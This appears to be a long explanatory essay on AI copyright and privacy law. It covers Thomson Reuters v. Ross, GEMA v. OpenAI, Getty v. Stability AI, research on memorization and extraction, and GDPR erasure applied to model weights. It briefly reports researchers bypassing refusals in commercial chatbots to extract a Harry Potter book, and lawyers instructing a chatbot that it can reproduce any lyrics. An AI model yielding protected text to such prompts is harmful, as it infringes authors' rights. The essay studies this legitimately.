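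If the model gives the great passage 1.0 and the irrelevant one 1.5, their order is wrong and the error is 0.97. A training step might move the scores to 1.2 and 1.3, which cuts the error to 0.74, and later steps would put them in the right order. The words of the headnote go in as part of the question, but the procedure rewards the model for agreeing with the drafters' grades, not for reproducing those words. The top grades mostly followed links that Westlaw's editors had made.

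### 2023: did the AI only study language patterns?

Ross asked Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, to apply the cases on *intermediate copying*, in which a company copies a work while making a product that contains none of the copied expression. In a 1992 case, the games company Accolade had copied Sega's software to find out what a cartridge needed to run on a Sega console. In a 2000 case, Connectix had copied Sony's software to build a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Both companies won on fair use, although Connectix competed directly with Sony.

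Ross said that its AI had studied the headnotes only to analyze language patterns and gave users nothing but public judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had copied its editors' creative decisions to replicate them. In its view, turning the headnotes into numbers was merely translation, which a copyright owner has the right to control.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2023) held that a jury had to decide which side had described Ross's training correctly. The use was transformative if the AI "only studied the language patterns in the headnotes" to learn how to find quotations, but not if Ross had used the text to make its AI reproduce the editors' drafting. He also made the third fair use factor, the amount copied, depend on how the AI worked.

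A model that only ranks passages produces only scores, so it can't reproduce anybody's drafting. But "only studied the language patterns" leaves out the grades. Training pushed the model towards the editors' judgment about which passage best supports which point of law, and that judgment is more than a pattern in the language. So a jury could accurately have found that the model replicated the editors' choices but not their wording, and that finding would have fit neither of Bibas's two options. He did write that the heart of a headnote was its original expression and not its link to the opinion, which suggests that Ross would have won on that finding.

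### 2025: a different question

Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that in August 2024, two days before the trial, the judge postponed it and invited new motions. The case never reached the jury, and in February 2025, after comparing 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the judicial opinions, he ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of them.

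Judge Bibas first changed his mind about whether headnotes are original enough for copyright. In 2023 he had thought this depended on how far a headnote's words differed from the opinion's. Now he compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. By that reasoning, even a headnote that quoted the opinion word for word could qualify.

Bibas decided fair use without choosing between the two descriptions of the AI that he had meant to put to the jury. He accepted that Ross had "turned the headnotes into numerical data about the relationships among legal words", and that this made the first factor much trickier. But he now thought the intermediate-copying cases didn't apply, because they concerned computer code, which is mostly functional, and the copying in them had been necessary to get at ideas accessible only through the code.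 Ross had copied ordinary prose about opinions that anyone could read. He therefore looked at Ross's broad purpose, which was to build a competing research tool more easily, and found that the use was not transformative.

How the system worked still mattered on the third factor, which Bibas decided in Ross's favour because no user ever received a headnote. Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor, market harm, for two reasons. Ross had set out to replace Westlaw, and Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for data to train legal AI. Four months later, Alsup and Chhabria refused to count that kind of lost licence fee.

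Matthew Sag, whose theory of non-expressive use would cover Ross's tool, found the reasoning thin. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025), he complained that Judge Bibas had not dealt with comparable precedents, such as those on plagiarism detectors and the digitization of libraries for text analysis. He also questioned the idea of necessity. Bibas had distinguished the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling that Google could copy part of the Java programming language for its Android phones. Sag pointed out that other smartphones worked without it, and that Google needed the copy only to make development easier for Java programmers. Whether copying is "necessary" depends on how narrowly a judge defines the goal, and Ross could have defined its goal as training on questions phrased the way lawyers phrase them.

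### 2026: "an ordinary copyright case"

On appeal, Ross tried to make the technology the centre of the case. Its lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges instead spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

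Montgomery-Reeves, writing for all three judges, opens by calling AI "a powerful machine learning technology" that will affect how Americans work, make art and study law. She soon writes that the case is "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross's framing makes it appear to concern the future of legal AI.

Montgomery-Reeves explains AI in one footnote. A program analyzes examples of inputs paired with outputs and, given enough of them, learns to recognize which outputs respond to which inputs. This is accurate for Ross, whose memos were such pairs, but only partly true of AI in general because it leaves out reinforcement learning. She uses "learn" in its technical sense and never compares the program with a human reader. Her explanation does not seem to have hurt Ross's case.

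The description of training didn't help Ross either, because the court's reasoning hardly depends on it. According to Brinsa, the court accepted that using headnotes in training was "arguably" slightly different from showing them to lawyers. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The court also held that "ease is not a justification for copying". The software cases depended on the copying being necessary, but Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

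That last step does depend on a claim about training, that Ross could have obtained suitable data without the headnotes. The claim is plausible, since a lawyer can read an opinion and write a question about it, and the obstacle is the cost of the lawyer's time.

The appeals court also reversed the trial judge's view of the third factor. Ross had stressed that it took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. That is roughly the number Thomson Reuters originally complained of, and ten times the 2,243 in the ruling. The court answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross took more than it needed.

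| | 2023 | February 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the training | Either studying language patterns or replicating the editors' drafting | Turning headnotes into numerical data | Learning from paired examples which passages answer a question |
| Purpose | For the jury | Against Ross | Against Ross |
| Nature of the work | Leaned towards Ross | For Ross | Slightly for Ross |
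| Amount | Leaned towards Ross, for the jury | For Ross | Against Ross |
| Market | For the jury | Against Ross | Against Ross |
| Result | Trial | Not fair use | Not fair use |

The strongest fact in Ross's favour was that no customer ever saw a headnote. This won Ross one fair use factor in 2025 but almost nothing in 2026. Ross's conduct didn't help its case either. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the court recounts that Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login and that one employee posed as a solo practitioner.

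### Generative and non-generative AI

Bibas had warned readers that "only non-generative AI is before me today", and Montgomery-Reeves likewise notes that Ross's AI would not create any new expression. That is correct, but it describes the model's output, and the copying done in training is much the same for generative and non-generative AI. Sag called the distinction "murky" in 2025 because Bibas hadn't explained why it should matter.

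Lawyers can use this distinction for either side. A search tool that returns only public opinions can't print a headnote or flood the market with new ones, so it doesn't cause the dilution that worried Chhabria. On that view, Ross had a stronger fair use defense than Meta did. But a company whose product creates nothing new also has a weaker argument that its copying served a new purpose or character, which is how Alsup used the distinction against Ross.

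Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the Third Circuit's reasoning should concern generative AI developers who rely on fair use. Part of that reasoning carries over easily, since a newspaper can argue that a chatbot trained on its articles answers questions that readers used to bring to the paper. The point about necessity carries over less well, because Ross could have commissioned 25,000 fresh questions, but no developer can commission trillions of words. A developer would have to rely on free text or pay for licences.

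### The best case for each side

Several amicus briefs supported Ross. In *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, Tushnet (2025) announced one that she filed with Sag and three other law professors, arguing that the training was fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed another with library associations and the Internet Archive. Newer companies in Ross's line of business filed a third, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

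The best technical argument for Ross is that the wording of the headnotes was converted to numbers for training and never appeared in the output. The model learned to recognize which public passages answer which questions, and copyright doesn't protect that. Ross also told the appeals court that the relevant market was the one for headnotes, and that no market existed for headnotes as search tools or as training data.

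Some of Ross's defenders think the case should have ended on the *merger* doctrine, before the court reached fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. An editor who must state one point of law accurately, briefly and in something close to the court's language has few ways to word it. Bibas thought there were many. Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), says the Third Circuit got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice.

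Thomson Reuters, which the Copyright Alliance (2025) supported with its own brief, could answer that Ross wanted the headnotes for the editors' work. The editors had already read each opinion, isolated a point, put it into words and found the passage that supported it. Ross trained a model on the headnotes and used it to compete with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two products directly, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters also trains its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes, so the two companies were using the same text for the same purpose.

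This account of competition is hard to fault, but it is weaker as a copyright argument. The editors' most useful contribution to the model was probably the link between a point of law and a passage, which is close to a fact. Copyright also rewards originality rather than effort, as Bibas noted when he upheld Westlaw's numbering system. Ross's argument, in turn, leaves out the copying that took place before any training, when LegalEase copied the editors' wording into the memos and Ross copied the memos onto its servers.

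### Leaving the model closed

Because of that early copying, the Third Circuit could decide the case without asking what the model had retained. One advantage of this approach is that a jury did not have to choose between expert accounts of a system that had been out of service for years. Another is that the ruling won't become obsolete when engineers change their methods. The approach also prevents a company from excusing a copy just by putting a model between the copy and the customer.

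Describing training as copying by a competitor makes it harder to measure the harm from the copying. Suppose LegalEase had kept Westlaw's choice of passages but written every question in fresh words. Ross's model would probably have worked about as well, and the same law firms might have left Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters would have had a much weaker claim. In 2023 Bibas had recognized that a loss generally falls outside copyright's concern if it doesn't come from the taking of protected expression. To apply that rule to Ross, a judge would need to know how much the copied wording contributed. Engineers could estimate this by training the same ranker on questions written from the opinions alone and comparing the results, but nobody has a reason to do so once a court treats the competing product as the harm.

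### Rehearing

Ross asked on 7 October for three more weeks to seek rehearing by the full Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters didn't object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross then filed the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Ross has also said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

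Law360 reported in October that copyright lawyers expected pending AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. The ruling binds trial judges only within the Third Circuit. Judge Stein in New York and the judges hearing the California cases can follow its reasoning but don't have to.

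## Do model weights contain copies? GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI

Two European courts had already ruled on what a finished model contains, a question the Third Circuit could leave aside in *Ross*. They reached opposite results in November 2025. On 4 November, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that two OpenAI models contained copies of nine German song lyrics.

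Whether model weights contain copies matters even if no user ever sees a memorized work. If a model contains a copy of a novel, training made that copy, and anyone who duplicates the weights makes another. Lemley and Cooper point out that a company like Meta, which publishes weights for download, could then owe more in damages than a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. They see no policy reason for the difference.

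### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Bavaria's public legal database lists the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

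OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics of all nine songs. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and the first two verses. For some of the tests, they set up a custom chatbot, turned off its web search and told it in the instructions that it was an expert who could reproduce any song's lyrics correctly. The answers contained altered but clearly recognizable lyrics.

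OpenAI described its models in terms familiar from the American cases. It said that a model stores no particular training text and that the weights reflect relationships among all the words in the training data. It called memorization merely a name for outputs that happen to match that data. It also said that the probabilities that produce a song text do not exist in the model until someone types a prompt. GEMA replied that the lyrics sat in the weights complete and unchanged, that the errors in the output came from the random element in decoding, and that the chatbot worked like a database for memorized texts.

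OpenAI's lawyers wrote a riddle of thirteen questions with one-word answers to show that a user can make a chatbot print almost anything. One question asked for another word for "without breath", one for the product of six and six, and one for an electrical device with blades that moves air. Together, the answers made two lines of "Atemlos" and two lines of "36 Grad", another of the nine songs. The judges thought that the example helped GEMA, because the riddle practically dictated the lines, whereas GEMA's lawyers had typed short questions with little more than a title in them.

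The court then inferred memorization because the lyrics had been in the training data, simple questions produced them in the output, and texts of that length and complexity are not reproduced by chance. It cited *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that GEMA had submitted as evidence.

The court applied section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive. The directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent. Germany's highest civil court counts as a reproduction any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, if necessary with the help of a device. The lyrics met this test because a screen and a simple question were enough to make them perceptible. OpenAI objected that with every earlier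 technology one could point to the data that embodied the work, even if the data was in fragments. The judges answered that the law does not require this. They compared the weights with an MP3 file, which discards the parts of the sound that people can't hear and still counts as a copy, and with a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file.

The judges said they didn't have to choose between the two accounts of how a model works. In their view, it made no difference whether the model is described as storing the lyrics or, in OpenAI's terms, as having weights that reflect what it learned, as long as the lyrics can be retrieved. The MP3 comparison therefore matters little to the ruling. It shows that a copy can take a very different form from the original, which European courts had already settled.

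Most of the court's technical account is accurate. It calls the candidates for the next token "logits", which are the raw scores the model gives those candidates, but this mistake didn't affect the ruling. OpenAI's remark about probabilities is true but doesn't help its case much. A computer calculates the probabilities from the numbers in the weights, just as a player calculates the sound from the numbers in an MP3 file, and the same weights and prompt give essentially the same probabilities each time.

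The court went beyond its evidence in one respect, when it wrote that training had taken the lyrics over completely into the weights. The outputs contained errors, so they showed at most that the weights held recognizable parts. GEMA's explanation for the errors is plausible, and engineers could have checked it by looking at the probability of each word, which OpenAI's programming interface reports, but the court found this unnecessary. The result didn't depend on completeness, because reproducing a recognizable part also infringes.

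OpenAI's main defence was the exception for text and data mining, which EU lawmakers introduced in 2019. It allows people to copy works for automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. The court divided the process into three phases: assembling the training data, training, and using the model. It accepted that the exception applies to AI and covers the copies made in assembling the data, but did not extend it to copies that remain in the weights, because these serve no further analysis. OpenAI's own evidence also counted against it, because the company had called the reproduction of training texts a "rare bug", and it is hard to describe an unintended copy as one made for data mining.

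The court also wrote that if developers can't prevent memorization with current methods, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Read literally, this would leave most developers in Germany without the exception. OpenAI had told the court that it couldn't rule out memorized outputs entirely, and Lemley and Cooper also doubt that anyone can eliminate memorization. A narrower reading would remove the exception only for works that a model turns out to memorize. That fits better with the rest of the ruling but gives developers little guidance, because they can't tell in advance which works those will be.

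The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, and held it liable for the outputs. It rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

### Getty's photographs in London

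During the High Court trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. That left a claim about importing. British law forbids dealing in an "infringing copy", which section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines to include an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright.

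Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy whatever they contained, because making them had involved copying its photographs, which would have been an infringement in Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a set of weights could be an "article". But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and by Getty's own account the weights had never stored a copy of its photographs.

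The judgment, in a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, describes the weights as numbers that "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and adds that a single image has only a limited effect on them. That is a fair description for an ordinary image among billions. It is less accurate for an image that appears in the training data many times, and Lemley and Cooper cite research that extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. The way Getty argued the case gave the court no reason to examine the limits of this description.

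Norton Rose Fulbright's commentary *A landmark decision in Munich* calls the technical arguments about weights decisive. That overstates their role, since the parties agreed on the point those arguments would have had to prove. The same commentary mentions that the court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* found limited trade mark infringement because Getty's watermark had appeared in some generated images, which seems to conflict with the idea that the model kept nothing. The simple explanation is that the watermark appears on a great many of Getty's pictures, so training repeatedly pushed the weights towards reproducing it, while any one photograph may have left almost no trace.

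| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Evidence about the weights | Recognizable lyrics in answers to simple questions | Agreement that the weights stored no photograph |
| Legal words | Reproduction "by any means and in any form" | "Infringing copy" |
| Description of the weights | Lyrics in scattered form, however one explains it | Numbers shaped by the images, which the weights do not store |
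| Result | The models contain copies | The model is not a copy |

The two rulings are consistent. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph on request, the London court would have had to decide, as the Munich court did, whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work it can reproduce.

### Appeals and the Court of Justice

An appeal against the Munich ruling is pending before the city's Higher Regional Court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in Hogan Lovells' list of AI cases. The Bavarian database gives a case number for the appeal but no decision date. In London, Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

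TechnoLlama's blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* disagrees with some of the Munich court's language about texts being "contained" in a model but accepts that a reproduction took place. According to the abstract of Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026), *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)*, the court found that AI training creates reproductions inside generative models. That is broader than the ruling, which concerned nine texts that the court had found to be memorized. The court also recognized, when discussing data mining, that training can extract information without reproducing anything.

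On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train such a model, and expressly covers copying in the United States.

GEMA had asked the Munich judges to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what the directive means, but they decided the case themselves. Earlier in 2025, a Hungarian court had referred questions to the Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), which was then pending (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Like Company, a news publisher, complained that Google's chatbot had given a user text that partly matched one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether displaying such text communicates it to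 the public, whether training is a reproduction, whether the data mining exception covers training, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot produces at a user's request.

In its question about training, the Hungarian court describes a model that developers build by observing and matching patterns, so that the model learns to recognize linguistic patterns. OpenAI favoured this description in Munich. It is true of most of what training does, but it leaves out the passages that a model keeps nearly word for word. A ruling that answers the question as worded might therefore leave open whether those passages are copies, which was the issue in GEMA.

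### What extraction measures

In a typical extraction test, researchers give a model a short stretch of a text, often fifty tokens, and measure how likely it is to continue with exactly the next fifty. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With an average of 0.99 for each token (the average that gives the same product), the sum is:

0.99 × 0.99 × … (fifty times) = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

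So the passage comes out whole about 60% of the time. Small changes in the average make an enormous difference to the result:

| Average probability of each token | Chance of the exact fifty-token passage |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | About 95% |
| 0.99 | About 60% |
| 0.90 | About 0.5% |
| 0.87 | About 0.1% |
| 0.50 | Less than one in a thousand trillion |

A model that gives the right next word a probability of one half predicts English rather well, but it will practically never reproduce a passage by accident. Lemley and Cooper report a matching experiment in which they and their colleagues measured the same models on books the models could not have memorized, such as sequels published after training had finished. The probabilities of reproducing a passage lay between about 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. The chance of winning an American Powerball jackpot with one ticket is about 34 million times the higher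 figure. So when a model reproduces a passage even once in a thousand attempts, luck and a good command of the author's style can't explain it.

A different sum often appears in arguments that models keep nothing. Emad Mostaque, whose remark about compression came up earlier, spoke of two billion images and a file of two to four gigabytes. Taking the larger file:

4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,000,000,000 images = 2 bytes per image

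Two bytes are barely enough for two letters of text, and the originals averaged about 50,000 bytes each, so the file can't hold all the pictures. But two bytes is only an average, and it doesn't rule out full copies of particular pictures. If the weights held a thousand of the images in full, at 50,000 bytes each, those copies would take up 50 million bytes, a little over 1% of the file, and the average for all the others would drop only from 2 bytes to about 1.98.

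General figures for text have the same weakness. GEMA told the court that models memorize at least 1% of their training data, and published estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. Lemley and Cooper explain that each estimate is an average for a particular model, data set and way of prompting. Their example is a 2025 paper that measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight in small models under special training conditions, which at least one news report then presented as a fact about language models in general.

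### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

In a study of models that anyone can download, Cooper, Lemley and seven co-authors gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The two texts matched by 99.2% on a simple measure of similarity, and most of the differences were in formatting or spelling. The decoding rule had no random element, so the same prompt produces the same book each time on the hardware they used. For every stretch of the novel, the model's chance of getting the next fifty tokens exactly was above 95%, or about 0.999 per token on average. Given only the first sentence of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same model produced hundreds of pages of the novel nearly word for word.

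The researchers compared the output with the British edition, the one in Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta had used for training. Llama generated the book with American spelling, so it had presumably been trained on other copies as well, perhaps many, which would help explain why it memorized the book so thoroughly.

They then tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Prompts of several lengths never produced a near-verbatim passage. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote a plausible pastiche in the voice of a hard-boiled narrator and supplied the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt. So the weights hold some information about the book, including who is in it, but apparently not its text. This agrees with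 what Meta's expert found in *Kadrey*.

Results for one model also don't carry over to related models. Earlier Llama models of similar size had memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. Testing all the training data is impractical too. The researchers used more than a year of graphics processor time to test roughly two hundred books, about 0.1% of Books3, which is itself a small part of what Meta trained on.

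Products with filters are harder to test. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, published by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues in January 2026, reports tests on four commercial systems from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 produced about 77% and 70% of the first *Harry Potter* book, in long near-verbatim stretches, without any attempt to bypass refusals. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude produced about 96% of the book and GPT-4.1 about 4%. The researchers used different settings for each system, so the percentages are a poor guide to which model had memorized more, and GPT-4.1's 4% may reflect its refusals as much as a lack of memorization. The results show that a model can hold a book that its ordinary customers would never receive, which is the situation Alsup assumed in *Bartz*.

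### "Memorization" and "compression" as claims of fact

Much of the scholarly dispute over these results is about terminology. Cooper and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, wrote the definition of memorization that many participants now use or criticize. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece from the model. They call it *extraction* when a user gets such a copy out on purpose, and *regurgitation* when the model outputs one, whether or not the user wanted it. Most learning isn't memorization in this sense, because most of what a model does draws on many texts at once. How much a model memorizes depends partly on choices its developer makes about the data and the training.

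Cooper and Grimmelmann were answering an argument that followed the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this misuse and said that the *Times* must have manipulated the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one might as well sue a toothpick company, because with the right way of measuring and translating a toothpick you can find any article in it. But you would have to know the article already and build it into your measurements. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, a prompt only brings out what the weights already encode.

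Adi Haviv and colleagues dispute this in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). According to Lemley and Cooper, they argue that nobody can read training text directly from the weights, and that extraction depends so heavily on the prompt and the researcher's prior knowledge that it isn't evidence of a text in the model. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction with reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the scanner records only indirect signals and a second program turns them into an image. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no second program, since the model under test generates the text itself, and that a well-designed test rules out the prompt as the source. The experiments support Lemley and Cooper. If the prompt were the source, models should reproduce sequels published after training about as readily as books in the training data, but they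 reproduce the sequels many trillions of times less often. The criticism by Haviv and colleagues is fair for weak experiments, and Lemley and Cooper admit that some published work on extraction doesn't meet the standard.

Haviv and colleagues also suggest that what models memorize is mostly generic, functional or weakly protected text, but nobody has good numbers on how much of it fits that description. Models do often memorize text that nobody owns, such as the standard copyright notice at the front of a book. But *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are neither generic nor functional, so the claim can't settle any particular lawsuit.

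Aline Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) makes the filing-cabinet objection to "memorization" discussed earlier. According to Lemley and Cooper, Larroyed concludes that memorization is irrelevant to copyright. That doesn't follow, because the researchers' definition doesn't mention files and requires only that one can get the text back.

In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), Matthew Sag accepts that some instances of memorization matter for copyright, and argues that nobody can sharply separate memorizing from learning. Like some other scholars, he rejects the word "compression" because it suggests an MP3 file. Cooper and Grimmelmann allow for both this objection and the technical sense of the word by extending the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. They add that some parts of the picture are much less blurry than others.

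Nobody in this group denies that some models can reproduce some works, or claims that a model holds an orderly archive of all its training data. Their remaining factual disagreement is about how much creative text a given model retains, and better experiments could reduce it.

### "Copy" as a question of law

No experiment can settle whether memorized text in the weights is a "copy" in the legal sense. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that it is, though they take no view on whether such a copy infringes. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar position in its 2025 report. Lemley and Cooper summarize its argument as saying that the weights are stored in a tangible medium such as a disk, so anything in the weights is a fixed copy too. They criticize the Office for citing no cases. The argument also establishes only that the weights are on the disk, which nobody doubts, and leaves open the difficult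 question of when a work is in the weights.

The American copyright statute defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. The fixation must be stable enough to last more than a transitory period. Lemley and Cooper found that the definition contradicts itself, because it counts a work as fixed only if the author authorized the fixation. Under a literal reading, no infringing copy could exist. Courts have ignored this problem, but it makes the text a poor guide to a new technology.

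They look instead at how much a user has to put in to get the work out. A file name is enough to retrieve a file. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but you have to type the play to get it, so nobody would say that Word contains it. GEMA's questions belong near the file-name end of this scale, and OpenAI's riddle near the Word end. Lemley and Cooper conclude that American courts will probably adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book and, on present evidence, none of *Sandman Slim*.

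The hard cases are those in between, such as a passage that comes out once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 outputs are new texts, and it would be absurd to say that the model had stored them all beforehand, since there are more possible outputs than atoms in the observable universe. On this reasoning, the model didn't store the matching output either, and made it only when prompted. But each of the other outputs may have had a probability of one in a hundred million, which would make the memorized passage 100,000 times more likely than any of them. Lemley and Cooper take this objection seriously but tentatively conclude that such a passage is probably not a copy in the legal sense. They compare the model to a collection of ingredients that has not yet been made into a meal.

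Their test has two awkward features. First, the result depends on the decoding rule, as Lemley and Cooper acknowledge. A rule that searches for the most probable continuation can return a one-in-a-thousand passage every time if the alternatives are even less probable, so the same weights could count as containing a work under one rule but not under another. Second, the result depends on the state of research. A model that contains no copy of a novel today could count as containing one next year because somebody has found a better extraction method. That is tolerable for a rule of evidence, but a company should be able to tell from a definition of infringement when it is breaking the law.

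An AI developer could still win an American case after a finding that the weights contain a copy. A court could treat a copy that users can hardly reach as too trivial to count, though Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend the existing doctrine. It could also find that the copy is fair use for the same reasons as the training. European law has no general defence like fair use, which is one reason the Munich court's decision on the data mining exception mattered so much.

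Lemley and Cooper don't like the test they predict. They would rather ask whether a model's output infringes and disregard any copy that never reaches a person. Haviv and colleagues, and separately the law professor Oren Bracha, argue that copyright law already works this way. Lemley and Cooper doubt that it does, because American courts have protected works that their authors never meant to communicate to the public, such as J.D. Salinger's private letters.

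The choice between these rules affects what a company in OpenAI's position would have to do to comply. Under a rule about outputs, GEMA would still have won over the lyrics that ChatGPT gave GEMA's lawyers, and OpenAI could have complied by blocking them with a filter. A filter doesn't change the weights, so it can't cure an infringement that lies in the weights themselves. OpenAI also told the Munich judges that no one yet knows how to make a trained model unlearn a particular text. GEMA answered that the company could buy licences or train a new model on properly deduplicated data.

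## Taking data back out: privacy law and orders to delete models

A company that can't remove a copyrighted text from its model can often buy a licence for it. Personal data is a harder problem under European data protection law, because individuals have a right to have their data erased, and most people whose names and opinions appear in a training set have never dealt with the company that trained on it.

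### A right designed for files

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects *personal data*, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Article 17 lets people require a company to erase such data in several cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, has processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complicated requests.

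The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but its meaning is clear for a customer database. An employee searches for the customer's name and deletes the record there and in the backups. The right to erasure is based on the assumption that data has a location and that a company can remove one person's data without affecting anyone else's. That is true of chat logs and training sets, though it is hard to find every mention of one person among a training set's trillions of tokens. Model weights are different because training on each text adjusts all of them at once and leaves no record to delete.

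### Hamburg: a language model stores no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model's weights contain no personal data, so a company can store the model without processing any. On this view, people's rights to access, correct and erase their data apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself. The authority also thought that unlawful training by a developer didn't affect other companies' right to use the model.

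The Hamburg DPA's technical argument starts from tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3 splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller". The model holds only relationships between tokens, for instance that "ller" follows " Mü" more often than "he" does ("he" would make *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person. The Hamburg DPA found no such link in a token or in the numbers that relate tokens to each other.

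The Hamburg authority's account of tokens is accurate, but its argument would also imply that a letter about Mia Müller contains no personal data, because a word processor stores the letter as numbers, none of which relates to her. The letter clearly does contain personal data, because the numbers relate to her in combination. Similarly, if a model reliably completes a politician's name with the right date of birth, its weights link that date to that politician, even if one can also call the link a linguistic pattern. The authority added that a model's output is always newly created and never a simple reproduction, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's copy of *Harry Potter*. Its description is probably right about most models, though, when it comes to a private person whose name appears on one web page.

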